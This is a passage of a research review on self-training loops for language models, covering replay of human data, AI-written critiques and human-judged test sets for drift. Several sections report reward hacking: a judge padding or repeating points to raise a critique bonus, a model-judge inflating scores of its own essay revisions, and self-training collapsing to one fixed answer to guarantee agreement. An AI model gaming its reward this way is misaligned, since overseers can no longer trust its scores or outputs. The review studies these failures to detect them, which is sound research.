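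The set-up was also more favourable than a typical self-feedback loop. The stand-in followed a correct procedure every time, and the task itself steadily supplied true answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. The researchers did not vary the number of queries or stop them partway through, so the totals do not show how many were needed.

### How R-Few uses human questions

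Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, replay human examples in a loop where a model writes its own questions and learns by answering them. Their method, R-Few, extends the earlier R-Zero, which uses no human examples. Two copies of a pretrained model take turns training. The challenger writes questions and the solver answers them.

The challenger's prompt contains between zero and five human examples, drawn at random each time. The solver then attempts each new question eight times. If p is the share of attempts that match the expected answer, the challenger's reward is

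1 − 2|p − 1/2| − (a penalty for repeating questions).

As in R-Zero, the expected answer to an invented question is the one the solver gives most often. Before the penalty, the challenger's reward for a question is 1 if four of the solver's eight attempts match that answer, 0.5 if six do, and 0 if all eight do. The reward is therefore highest when half of the attempts disagree with the answer that training will treat as correct, and that answer may well be wrong.

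Human questions come with answers, so they avoid this problem. The solver trains on both human and invented questions, keeping only those on which its success rate is between 30% and 70%. The human questions carry extra weight in its reward. The challenger trains for 5 steps, then the solver for 10, and they repeat this until the solver has trained for 100 steps.

The human examples came from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers that its developers mined from the web. Yu and colleagues randomly sampled either 1% of it (about 2,300 examples) or 5% (about 11,600). The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family.

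| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few averaged 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner while using a twentieth as much human data. That lead depends on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, where R-Few was 7.5 points ahead. Without AMC, its average would be 0.1 points lower than General-Reasoner's. With the smaller model, R-Few was 3.6 points behind overall. The results therefore support rough parity only with the larger model, which is still impressive for so few human examples.

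The evidence on drift comes from the challenger's questions. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It then recovered, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even if their content is much the same. In R-Few, variety and length stayed stable. The questions became harder under both methods, but Yu and colleagues attribute the added difficulty in R-Zero mainly to length.

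### Whether the human examples made the difference

R-Few and R-Zero differ in more than human data. R-Few also gives the challenger a short warm-up so that it follows the required format, and it selects the solver's questions differently. Yu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from the 5% version of the larger model, but they never removed only the human examples.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
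|---|---|---|
| R-Few, 5% | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| No challenger training | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No warm-up | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| R-Zero | 67.6 | 36.3 |

R-Few scores 3.4 points higher than R-Zero in mathematics. Removing either the warm-up or the selection by difficulty reduces that lead by 1.9 points, even with all the human examples kept. The human examples therefore probably account for only part of the lead. The two effects may overlap, so subtracting both from the lead would be wrong.

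The experiment also lacks a run of ordinary training on the 11,600 human examples without invented questions. If that run had scored close to 56, the self-play loop would have added little. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the examples in the challenger's prompt from those of the human questions in the solver's training set, and either could explain most of the gain.

The 1% and 5% figures also understate the role of human data in the loop, because they are shares of WebInstruct, not of the solver's training data. If each step uses 512 questions, as the batch size suggests, the solver trains on about 5,100 questions per cycle, less than half the number in the 5% sample. Human questions could therefore have made up much of the solver's training data, depending on how many passed the difficulty filter.

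The stable question variety is easier to attribute to the examples, but it may not show that they changed what the challenger learned. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* compares ways of generating 1,000 requests without any training and measures their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of meaning a set contains. Without seed examples, the most varied of four leading models scored 12.0. Prompting with the 175 human tasks from *Self-Instruct* as a dataset raised the score to 29.1, while the human tasks themselves scored 20.0. Most other ways of using the tasks also increased variety. Human examples can therefore make questions more varied just by being in the prompt. R-Few's measure also counts differences in wording rather than meaning, so a challenger that borrowed phrases from its examples would look varied.

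The paper is also unclear about the challenger's reward. It describes a term meant to keep questions close in meaning to the human examples, but this term appears in neither the reward formula nor the algorithm. If the researchers did use it, the reward may have done more than the prompts to keep the questions stable.

Yu and colleagues sampled examples from one subject at a time, which gives better evidence that the content of the human data matters. Examples from a subject tended to help most on questions about that subject, and mathematics examples helped most widely. Developers can apparently steer such a loop by choosing examples. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the loop would stay close to human judgement over a long run. Yu and colleagues describe R-Few as delaying the plateau seen in R-Zero, and 100 solver steps are too few to show what happens after that.

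### Documents as an alternative

A loop can also draw on outside information without human labels. In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger writes questions and takes their answers from documents in a large collection of web text. The solver doesn't have access to these documents, and the loop no longer has to treat the solver's most common answer as correct. *SPICE* rewards the challenger most when about half of the solver's attempts succeed, much as R-Few does.

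This method averaged 55.4 with the larger Qwen3 model, between the two versions of R-Few, and 51.4 with the smaller model, ahead of both. Yu and colleagues took these figures from the *SPICE* report and did not rerun the method under their own conditions, so small differences mean little. But a method with no labelled examples came close to R-Few at one size and beat it at the other, which suggests that the loop may mainly need reliable information from outside the model. Much of that information still comes from people, who wrote many of the documents, though not as training examples.

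This alternative suits questions whose answers can be found in a text. A document can show that hot water shrinks wool, but it is less useful for deciding whether someone would prefer three lines of advice or seven numbered steps.

### Replaying old comparisons

Preference training offers a more direct test of replay, because researchers can vary the share of old comparisons and keep the rest of the method the same. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, did this with a method called DICE. They started with a model that had already been through DPO and used the model's own probabilities to score its new answers:

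score(y) = β · ln(π_latest(y)/π_previous(y)) − α · (length of y).

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. An answer scored high if the last round of training had made it more likely. The researchers chose α so that preferred and rejected answers were about the same length on average. A share γ of each round's 9,600 pairs came from the data used in the original DPO training.

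The replayed pairs affect the judge as well as the model. In the second round, the judge favours answers that the first round made more likely. Replay in the first round therefore carries the original preferences into the second-round judge, which would otherwise reflect only what the model learned from its own labels.

Chen and colleagues tried γ at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that 50% worked best over two rounds. In the first round, replay had less effect than the length correction on AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, adjusted for answer length.

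| Share of old pairs | No length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 19.0% |

Replay added 2.6 points when the score favoured long answers, but almost nothing once the researchers corrected for length. The correction alone added 5.6 points and required no human data. As with the early stopping that Lin tested, a simple technical fix gave much of the benefit a developer might have expected from human anchor data.

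Too much replay harmed Zephyr, whose win rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6% after two rounds of training on old pairs alone. Keeping the reference model fixed raised this only to 5.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to stale data. Old pairs alone did no such damage to Llama-3 8B, but its win rate of 22.5% was still below the 27.6% it reached with DICE. New answers were thus more useful than old ones even though their labels were worse, which is a reason to want good labels on new answers.

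None of this directly tests human labels. GPT-4 labelled the replayed pairs, which come from UltraFeedback, although Chen and colleagues call them human preference data. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the results on AlpacaEval. Even with replay, the researchers saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

### Replaying human votes on images

In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to image generators, using real human preferences. They began with 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of the roughly 850,000 in a public dataset. After ordinary DPO on these, the generator made eight images for each new prompt, ranked them by its own probabilities, and paired the best with the worst. Each round mixed these pairs with the original human ones.

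To test the effect of mixing in human comparisons, He and colleagues ran the second round without them. All three measures in the table are automatic estimates of either how much people would like the images or how closely the images match the prompt.

| Stage, with the smaller generator | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO on human comparisons | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 |
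| After round one | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| After round two, with human comparisons | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| After round two, without them | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

He and colleagues describe the result without human comparisons as a significant performance drop. All three scores were lower than with mixing, but only PickScore fell below its level after round one, by 0.03. With the larger generator, PickScore fell by 0.02 in the second round even with human comparisons in the mixture, so a change of this size is weak evidence that removing human data made the loop deteriorate. The safer conclusion is that the loop improved more slowly without human comparisons.

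The researchers also observed more worrying changes in the run without human comparisons. Images from different random starting points became alike, the generator's scores for its own pairs became inflated, and its judgements became less accurate. These are all forms of drift and could do more damage in later rounds, but the run lasted only one round, so it can't show how much.

It is also unclear how much human data the mixture contained. He and colleagues set the ratio of human to generated data at 0.25, which suggests that a fifth or a quarter of the pairs were human. But in their algorithm, the mixing weight is the share of *generated* pairs, so a weight of 0.25 would mean that three-quarters of the pairs were human.

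After three rounds, the smaller generator scored higher on three of four measures than one trained on the full human dataset without a loop, though by only 0.01 on one of them. The other 94% of the human comparisons still appear to have helped when included in the seed. When He and colleagues started their loop from the full dataset, PickScore reached 21.27 after two rounds, compared with 20.95 when they started from 50,000 comparisons, although the prompts differed between these runs. On another set of prompts, the fourth round of the smaller loop raised two measures slightly and lowered two, so replay did not prevent the gains from levelling off.

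### Old answers against new ones

Human-written answers can stay useful longer than human comparisons, because a developer can pair the same good answer with whatever the model currently writes. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, the method that Alami and colleagues modified. SPIN does this pairing in every round and always treats the dataset's answer as the preferred one.

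In the wool example, SPIN would train the model to prefer the textile specialist's answer over a hot rinse in one round and over the invented stain remover in the next. SPIN can therefore counter a new habit without a new label, but only because it assumes that the dataset's answer is better than the model's.

Assuming that the dataset's answer is always better than the model's also limits how much the model can improve. If the model's answers become indistinguishable from the dataset's, the preferred and rejected answers follow the same distribution. Each pair is then as likely as its reverse, so the training signal averages to zero. Even if the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, training still treats it as the rejected one. Self-rewarding training doesn't have this limit because its judge can prefer a new answer, but that also means the judge's mistakes can make the model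 drift further.

The original SPIN experiments started from a version of Zephyr fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained it further with answers from the same collection. After one round, the model performed about as well as one trained by DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs, and after two rounds it did better on most benchmarks. These results are good evidence that developers can get more out of answers they already have, but weaker evidence about human data, because ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat dialogues. The researchers also tried training sets of 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 examples, but one of the two answers in every pair came from the dataset, so dataset answers always made up half the total.

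### How much human data each loop used

| Loop | Outside data returned in each round | Amounts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 6,000 to 24,000 queries in total to an algorithm standing in for a person | One amount per task |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 web questions; their share of the solver's training is not stated | 0%, 1% and 5% of WebInstruct |
| DICE | About 10,000 pairs with GPT-4 labels | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each round |
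| SAIL | 50,000 human comparisons, at an unclear share of each round | One mixture, and none |
| SPIN | Up to 50,000 answers from ChatGPT | Always half of the answers |

No study varied the share of human data finely enough to find a threshold. DICE tested the most levels, but they were 25 percentage points apart, and the replayed labels came from GPT-4. Its win rate after two rounds of training was highest at 50%, but that doesn't establish the smallest share that would stop errors from building up over many rounds, which is what the stability theorems address.

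R-Few's three levels of human data are more informative about small amounts, and they show no sudden change. With the larger model, the first 2,300 examples came with a gain of 1.4 points over R-Zero, though some of that gain came from other changes in the method. The next 9,300 added 1.6 points. The later examples therefore helped less on average, but the gains continued up to 5%, or about 11,600 examples.

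Looking for a fixed share may also be a mistake, because the same human data can lose value as the model improves. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* makes this argument about replay in general. Questions that helped an early model may be too easy for a later one, so they take up training time without teaching it anything. R-Few's difficulty filter drops human questions that the solver usually gets right, but if no one adds harder ones, the amount of human data in use will shrink as the solver improves.

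The same paper proposes checking old examples periodically and retiring those the model has mastered, but doesn't test the idea. Its one demonstration over several rounds used model-written labels. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and later rounds brought little or no further gain. The researchers attribute this to accumulated label errors. They did not test whether using fresh human labels from the third round on could restart the improvement.

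## Studies of human checks on AI-written critiques

Many AI judges write a critique of the answers before giving a verdict, and developers often train on both. A human preference label can expose a wrong verdict but not a wrong reason. For example, Yuan and colleagues kept a model-written explanation whenever its scores matched the human ranking, so nobody checked whether the explanation was true.

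### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B to the wool question. A person has labelled A as better because B's hot rinse shrinks wool. The judge also picks A, but its critique is "Both answers are accurate, and A is better because it is shorter." The judge has reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. If training rewards the verdict, it makes the whole critique more likely, so the judge learns that a hot rinse is acceptable and that shorter answers win. Given a three-line answer that includes a hot rinse and a sound seven-step answer that doesn't, it will probably choose the shorter one.

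A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, so it can easily reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among verdicts that matched the human preference, the critique was flawed 26% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, by contrast, a correct answer rarely came with invalid reasoning.

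Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Assuming they always did, the three judges' accuracies imply that 45% to 58% of flawed critiques came with the right verdict, about the rate expected from guessing.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the comparison treats the human critique as a complete list of valid reasons. If a person gives two reasons and the judge gives one of them plus another valid one, the overlap score is 0.5, which fails the cut-off the researchers later used in training.

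### Early studies with human readers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws. They trained a model on human-written critiques of summaries and on human judgements of whether its own critiques were valid. Labellers then looked for flaws in new summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt or edit. Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques.

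Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had deliberately hidden. That labeller later checked whether people had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

People made more criticisms with AI help, but the share that were valid barely changed, which implies that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Labellers edited only 15% of the AI critiques they adopted, perhaps because the critiques were good or because labellers accepted them too readily.

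More than a quarter of the criticisms people made without AI also failed the check. Either people make many mistakes when they criticise a summary, or they often disagree about what counts as a flaw. In both cases, one person's verdict on a critique is an unreliable standard.

OpenAI later used RLHF to train CriticGPT to point out problems in model-written code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that its critiques were preferred to human critiques in 63% of comparisons on code containing naturally occurring errors. Human evaluators also found that it caught more bugs than people paid to review code. The bug count is better evidence than the preference rate, because a preferred critique may still be inaccurate.

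The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than coding. AI checks can therefore help find errors in human anchor data too.

However, the critics invented some bugs, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. When a person worked with a critic, the pair caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the person mainly helped by removing false criticisms. In the 2022 study, people benefited mostly because the model pointed out real flaws they had missed. The tasks differ too much to measure a trend, but as critics get better at finding flaws, it makes sense for people to spend more time rejecting invented ones.

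### When a flawed critique still leads to a better answer

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The instruction to revise may therefore have mattered more than the critique's content.

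Saunders and colleagues found something similar with summaries. Revisions based on a critique were better than revisions made without one only when the model first picked the best of several critiques. Picking the best of several revisions made without a critique seemed to work better still.

The essay *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argues that training a model on its own output could magnify its existing errors, and cites a confused critique from Constitutional AI's published examples. It also cites earlier image classification research in which naive training on a model's own labels could reduce accuracy. It warns that a model with hidden goals would have more opportunity to conceal them if models did the checking. The essay favors designs in which a person makes the final judgement, informed by AI critiques.

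The essay concedes that experiments by then had found more benefit than harm. Constitutional AI also had some protection against bad critiques because the researchers trained the model on the revisions, not the critiques, so a false critique did no harm if the revision was good. A judge that learns to write critiques lacks this protection because it can learn false reasons from them.

### Rewarding a judge for the reasons people gave

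Wang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by rewarding a judge when its critique made the same main points as a human one. They first used 49 examples they had labelled by hand to test automatic ways of checking critiques.

| Checking model | Without the human critique | Compared with the human critique's main points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

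GPT-5-mini with a human critique was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. The sample is too small for fine comparisons, but a human critique led to a large gain for all three models.

In RM-NLHF, a judge receives no points for a wrong verdict and one point for a right one. It receives a bonus if GPT-5-mini finds enough overlap between its critique and the human one. Human critiques were available for 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM, trained on the pairs that had human critiques, predicted the bonus.

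The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained the same way without the bonus. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, which reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9.

Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of human critiques in a smaller experiment. Using human critiques for half the pairs and MetaRM's predictions for the other half worked about as well as using human critiques for all pairs. But rewarding critiques on one half and only verdicts on the other worked less well than rewarding only verdicts for all pairs.

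The experiment also gave evidence about drift. When the researchers kept MetaRM fixed, it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. Updating it throughout training kept it accurate. The updates required no new human writing because the researchers could compare the judge's latest critiques with the original human ones. Those human critiques stayed relevant because the answers they described never changed. A self-rewarding loop would need new human critiques, since its answers change.

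The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. When the bonus counted only how many of the human points a critique covered, the judge listed far too many points. Penalising extra points prevented this at first, but in longer training the judge repeated the same points, and the bonus rose while verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the checking model to give zero to repetitive critiques. Human critiques therefore did not prevent reward hacking, because a model still had to compare them with the judge's.

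The benefit carried over to some other uses of the judge. When the RM-NLHF judge chose the best of eight solutions to each programming problem, 86.0% of its choices passed the tests, compared with 75.0% for a judge trained only on verdicts and 77.1% with no selection. The researchers also used each judge to train another language model. The model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of its comparisons with the other model and lost 39.4%. AI evaluators made those comparisons, and the lead ranged from about 5 to 23 points depending on the evaluator, so the programming tests are stronger evidence.

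### EnGRICH: 12,000 human critiques among 60,000 pairs

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a single bonus. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use the individual points. They took 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques from the RM-NLHF data and added 48,000 pairs with preference labels only. Training works as follows:

1. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a rubric, here a short list of points that a good critique should make.
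2. A rubric writer learns to produce such lists from the question and the two answers alone. A verifier learns to mark whether a critique matches, misses or contradicts each point.
3. The judge writes eight critiques of each pair, each with a verdict, and the verifier scores them against a new rubric.
4. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the judge rewrites one critique using the rubric and the verifier's marks, but without seeing the correct verdict. The new version replaces the old one only if its verdict is right.
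5. The rubric writer keeps learning throughout. On the 12,000 pairs, its rubrics should rank the judge's critiques as the human-based rubrics do. On the other 48,000, they only have to score critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones.

If a critique matches m points, misses u and contradicts e, its score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with the right verdict gets a reward of 1 + 0.5q, and one with the wrong verdict gets 0. Suppose the rubric for the wool pair has three points: B's hot rinse shrinks wool, A's cool rinse is safe, and A is shorter. The last column shows each reward minus the average of the three rewards. Training makes critiques with a positive value in that column more likely.

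| Critique | Verdict | q | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's hot rinse shrinks wool, and A's cool rinse is safe | A | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.53 |
| Both are accurate, and A is shorter | A | 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.33 |
| B is more detailed | B | not used | 0 | −0.87 |

The false critique still gets a positive value of +0.33, the same as it would get if only verdicts counted, although the sound critique now gets more. If the third critique's verdict were also A and it received the same reward as the first, the false one would fall below the average. This reward therefore discourages false reasons mainly on pairs where the judge usually gets the verdict right.

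Li and colleagues trained judges from two open models. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and every row except the first uses the 12,000 human critiques.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH, rubric writer fixed after step 2 | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH, rubrics used only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.2% | 67.4% |
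| EnGRICH, without q in the reward | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Full EnGRICH scored about three points higher than training on verdicts alone. When the rubric writer's training stopped after step 2, almost none of that gain remained with Qwen, and Gemma did worse than with verdicts alone. The initial training on human critiques was therefore not enough, and most of the benefit depended on further training, which also used the preference labels on the other 48,000 pairs. RM-NLHF had almost no effect on average accuracy in this comparison, perhaps because it had a third as many human critiques as in its original experiment.

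Including q in the reward also improved the critiques. Among correct verdicts, the share with flawed critiques fell from 34% to 28% for Qwen and from 26% to 17% for Gemma. GPT-5.5 judged the critiques by comparing them with human ones.

Li and colleagues tested how much human data the method needs by keeping the same 60,000 pairs and using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. They report that benchmark accuracy, critique quality and rubric quality all improved with more human critiques, and that even a small number helped. The verifier improved only marginally, so human critiques seem to matter more for deciding what to check than for checking it.

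The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of human data, though. Each human critique came with a rubric from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than either judge, so the runs with more human critiques also had more rubrics from that model. Having Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same pairs without seeing the human critiques would have separated the two effects.

The researchers also used the Gemma judges to train a 4-billion-parameter language model for 100 steps. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, the model scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge, and 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge. This is the most direct evidence that better critiques can improve the model a judge trains, but it comes from a single short stage of training.

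### How to audit critiques

In an audit, people read a sample of AI critiques before developers train on them. Developers should draw a new random sample each round, because the critiques change as the judge changes. If the pairs already have human preference labels, most of the sample should come from critiques with correct verdicts, since developers can already find the wrong verdicts by checking them against the labels.

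Two people should read each critique independently. Before reading it, each should write down the main difference between the two answers, to avoid being led by the critique. Neither reader should know the other's verdict or whether a person or a model wrote the critique.

The sample should also include human-written critiques and some critiques with deliberate errors, to show how reliable the readers are. A 29% rejection rate for AI critiques would look alarming on its own, but much less so if readers also rejected 27% of human ones. The 2022 study found these rates for people working with and without AI, respectively.

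Readers should record the kind of error, because different errors need different remedies.

| Error | Example for the wool pair | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False praise | "Both answers are accurate" | Correct the critique and look for similar ones |
| Invented flaw | "A recommends bleach" | Remove the claim and look for similar ones |
| True but minor point | "B has too many steps", with no mention of the hot rinse | Add the main reason |
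| Repetition | The same point in three wordings | Change how the reward counts points |

Developers should decide how they will act on the results before anyone reads the sample. For example, if more than 5% of the sampled critiques contain false praise or an invented flaw, they might train on the verdicts alone. They might also have people rewrite the critiques on any topic where errors cluster. The 5% threshold is only an illustration, because the right one depends on how much harm a false reason could do.

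To measure what an audit changes, developers could train one copy of a model on the corrected critiques and another on the originals, then have people judge both models' answers. None of the studies described here did this. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH come closest because they compared training with and without human critiques, but they used those critiques to set rewards and did not have people correct the AI's critiques. Wang and colleagues report labelling only 49 AI critiques by hand, which they used to choose an automatic checker.

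## Human-judged test sets for detecting drift

Checking an AI judge's critiques can reveal what the judge gets wrong, but not whether the model's answers are getting worse. To find that out, developers need people to judge answers from every round, on prompts not used in training. Many of the experiments described so far used AI judges instead, partly because a human test has to be large to detect gradual drift.

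### Fifty prompts and much longer answers

Yuan and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 judge their self-rewarding models. For the human test, they drew 50 prompts at random from a test set of 256. For each prompt, they compared an answer from a baseline model, trained only on human-written answers, with answers from three stages of their system: after training on the seed data, after the first self-rewarding round and after the second. Three of the paper's authors judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority vote decided. Later stages had a larger advantage over the baseline, as they did when GPT-4 judged.

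In GPT-4's judgments on all 256 prompts, the model won 49.2% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 14.5% after the first self-rewarding round, then won 62.5% and lost 9.8% after the second. If human judges gave the same win and loss rates on 50 prompts, the model's lead (wins minus losses) would be 35 points after the first round and 53 after the second, each with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. Fifty prompts are enough to show that both models beat the baseline, but probably too few to show that the second round improved on the first.

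Over the same three stages, the average answer length on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552. The researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher scores, and leave open whether reward hacking took place. The human test doesn't settle this, because people may favour long answers too. The annotators may also have been able to guess from their length which answers came from the later models. Comparing only answers of similar length would have helped with both problems.

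### How many judgements a small fall requires

When a model wins about half of its comparisons, the 95% margin of error for n judgements is

1.96 × √(0.25/n).

For 50 judgements this is 14 points, so a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with anything from 36% to 64%.

Comparing two rounds takes more judgements, because both measurements contain error. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size d, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Each round then needs about

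(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d² = 3.92/d²

judgements.

| Fall to detect | Judgements per round |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |

At three minutes each, 1,570 judgements would take one person about 78 hours per round. Using the same prompts in both rounds reduces the number of judgements needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. If the verdict changes between rounds on only a quarter of the prompts, about 780 judgements per round are enough.

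Judging more prompts usually helps more than collecting several votes on each. Yuan and colleagues used 150 votes for each comparison with the baseline. If each vote had been on a different prompt, the margin of error would have been 8 points instead of 14. But single votes are less reliable than majorities, which moves the measured win rate towards 50%.

The raters can also change between rounds. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with expert judgement on executives' decisions, warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Testing newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. A developer can partly control for changes in raters by mixing answers from earlier rounds into each new batch without telling them. If the old answers' scores change, the raters' standards probably have too.

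Using a model to fill in missing labels makes a test set larger but doesn't add human judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test suite for self-improving agents with 54 code-quality items. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model. A pass rate based on the 15 human-scored items alone would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

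### Loops that an outside measure exposed

Large failures are easier to find. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, the same model both revised and judged college application essays. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 essays five times in four versions of the set-up, producing 460 revised essays per model. The researchers hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds, and three scored each essay. No annotator saw two drafts from the same series of revisions.

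With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and then levelled off, while the human scores fell at the last revision. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or got worse in the last few. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, whose later drafts people rated more highly.

A fresh copy of the judge could also have revealed the problem. It saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, and its scores were close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. A simple change to the judge's context therefore removed much of the inflation, though human scores were needed to show that the fresh copy was the one to trust. This experiment did not train any weights, but in self-rewarding training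 a fresh copy of the judge would have the same altered weights as the model, so it might share the error.

In mathematics, known answers can replace human ratings. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. They did not use the correct answers in training, but they tested the model on three sets of competition problems with known answers.

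At first, the method roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers. On the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing slow gains. The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at about the same time, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the model was improving. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which guarantees agreement.

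*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an odder example of the same failure. After 846 training steps on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward.

This kind of collapse is common but not inevitable. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy under majority voting fell sharply for three models, but a variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward, like the log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, makes the model certain of whichever answer was already most likely, right or wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when such rewards can replace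 checked answers, calls it an open question when training without labels works.

Some signs of drift can be detected without labels. In the DAPO run, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall, and the narrowing of R-Zero's questions was also visible without human help. But these signs show only that the model has changed, not whether it has become worse. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the models that had moved further from the starting point were more accurate. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small validation set with correct answers to decide when to stop training. Some test of this kind is necessary to tell a harmful change from a useful one.

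### Correcting an AI judge's average

An AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but its raw average is a poor measure of drift even if the judge itself never changes. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge accepts

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

A five-point fall in quality therefore lowers its score by only three points. The score is also too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more than 75% are.

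Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to correct the average. Let θ now be the share of answers that people would accept, and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge's bias is p − θ, so θ equals p minus the bias. A developer can estimate p precisely from a large set with AI verdicts alone, and the bias from a smaller set with both human and AI verdicts:

estimate = (AI judge's average on the large set) − (average of AI verdict minus human verdict on the checked set).

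*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for sets of any size, as long as the checked items are a random sample of the same answers.

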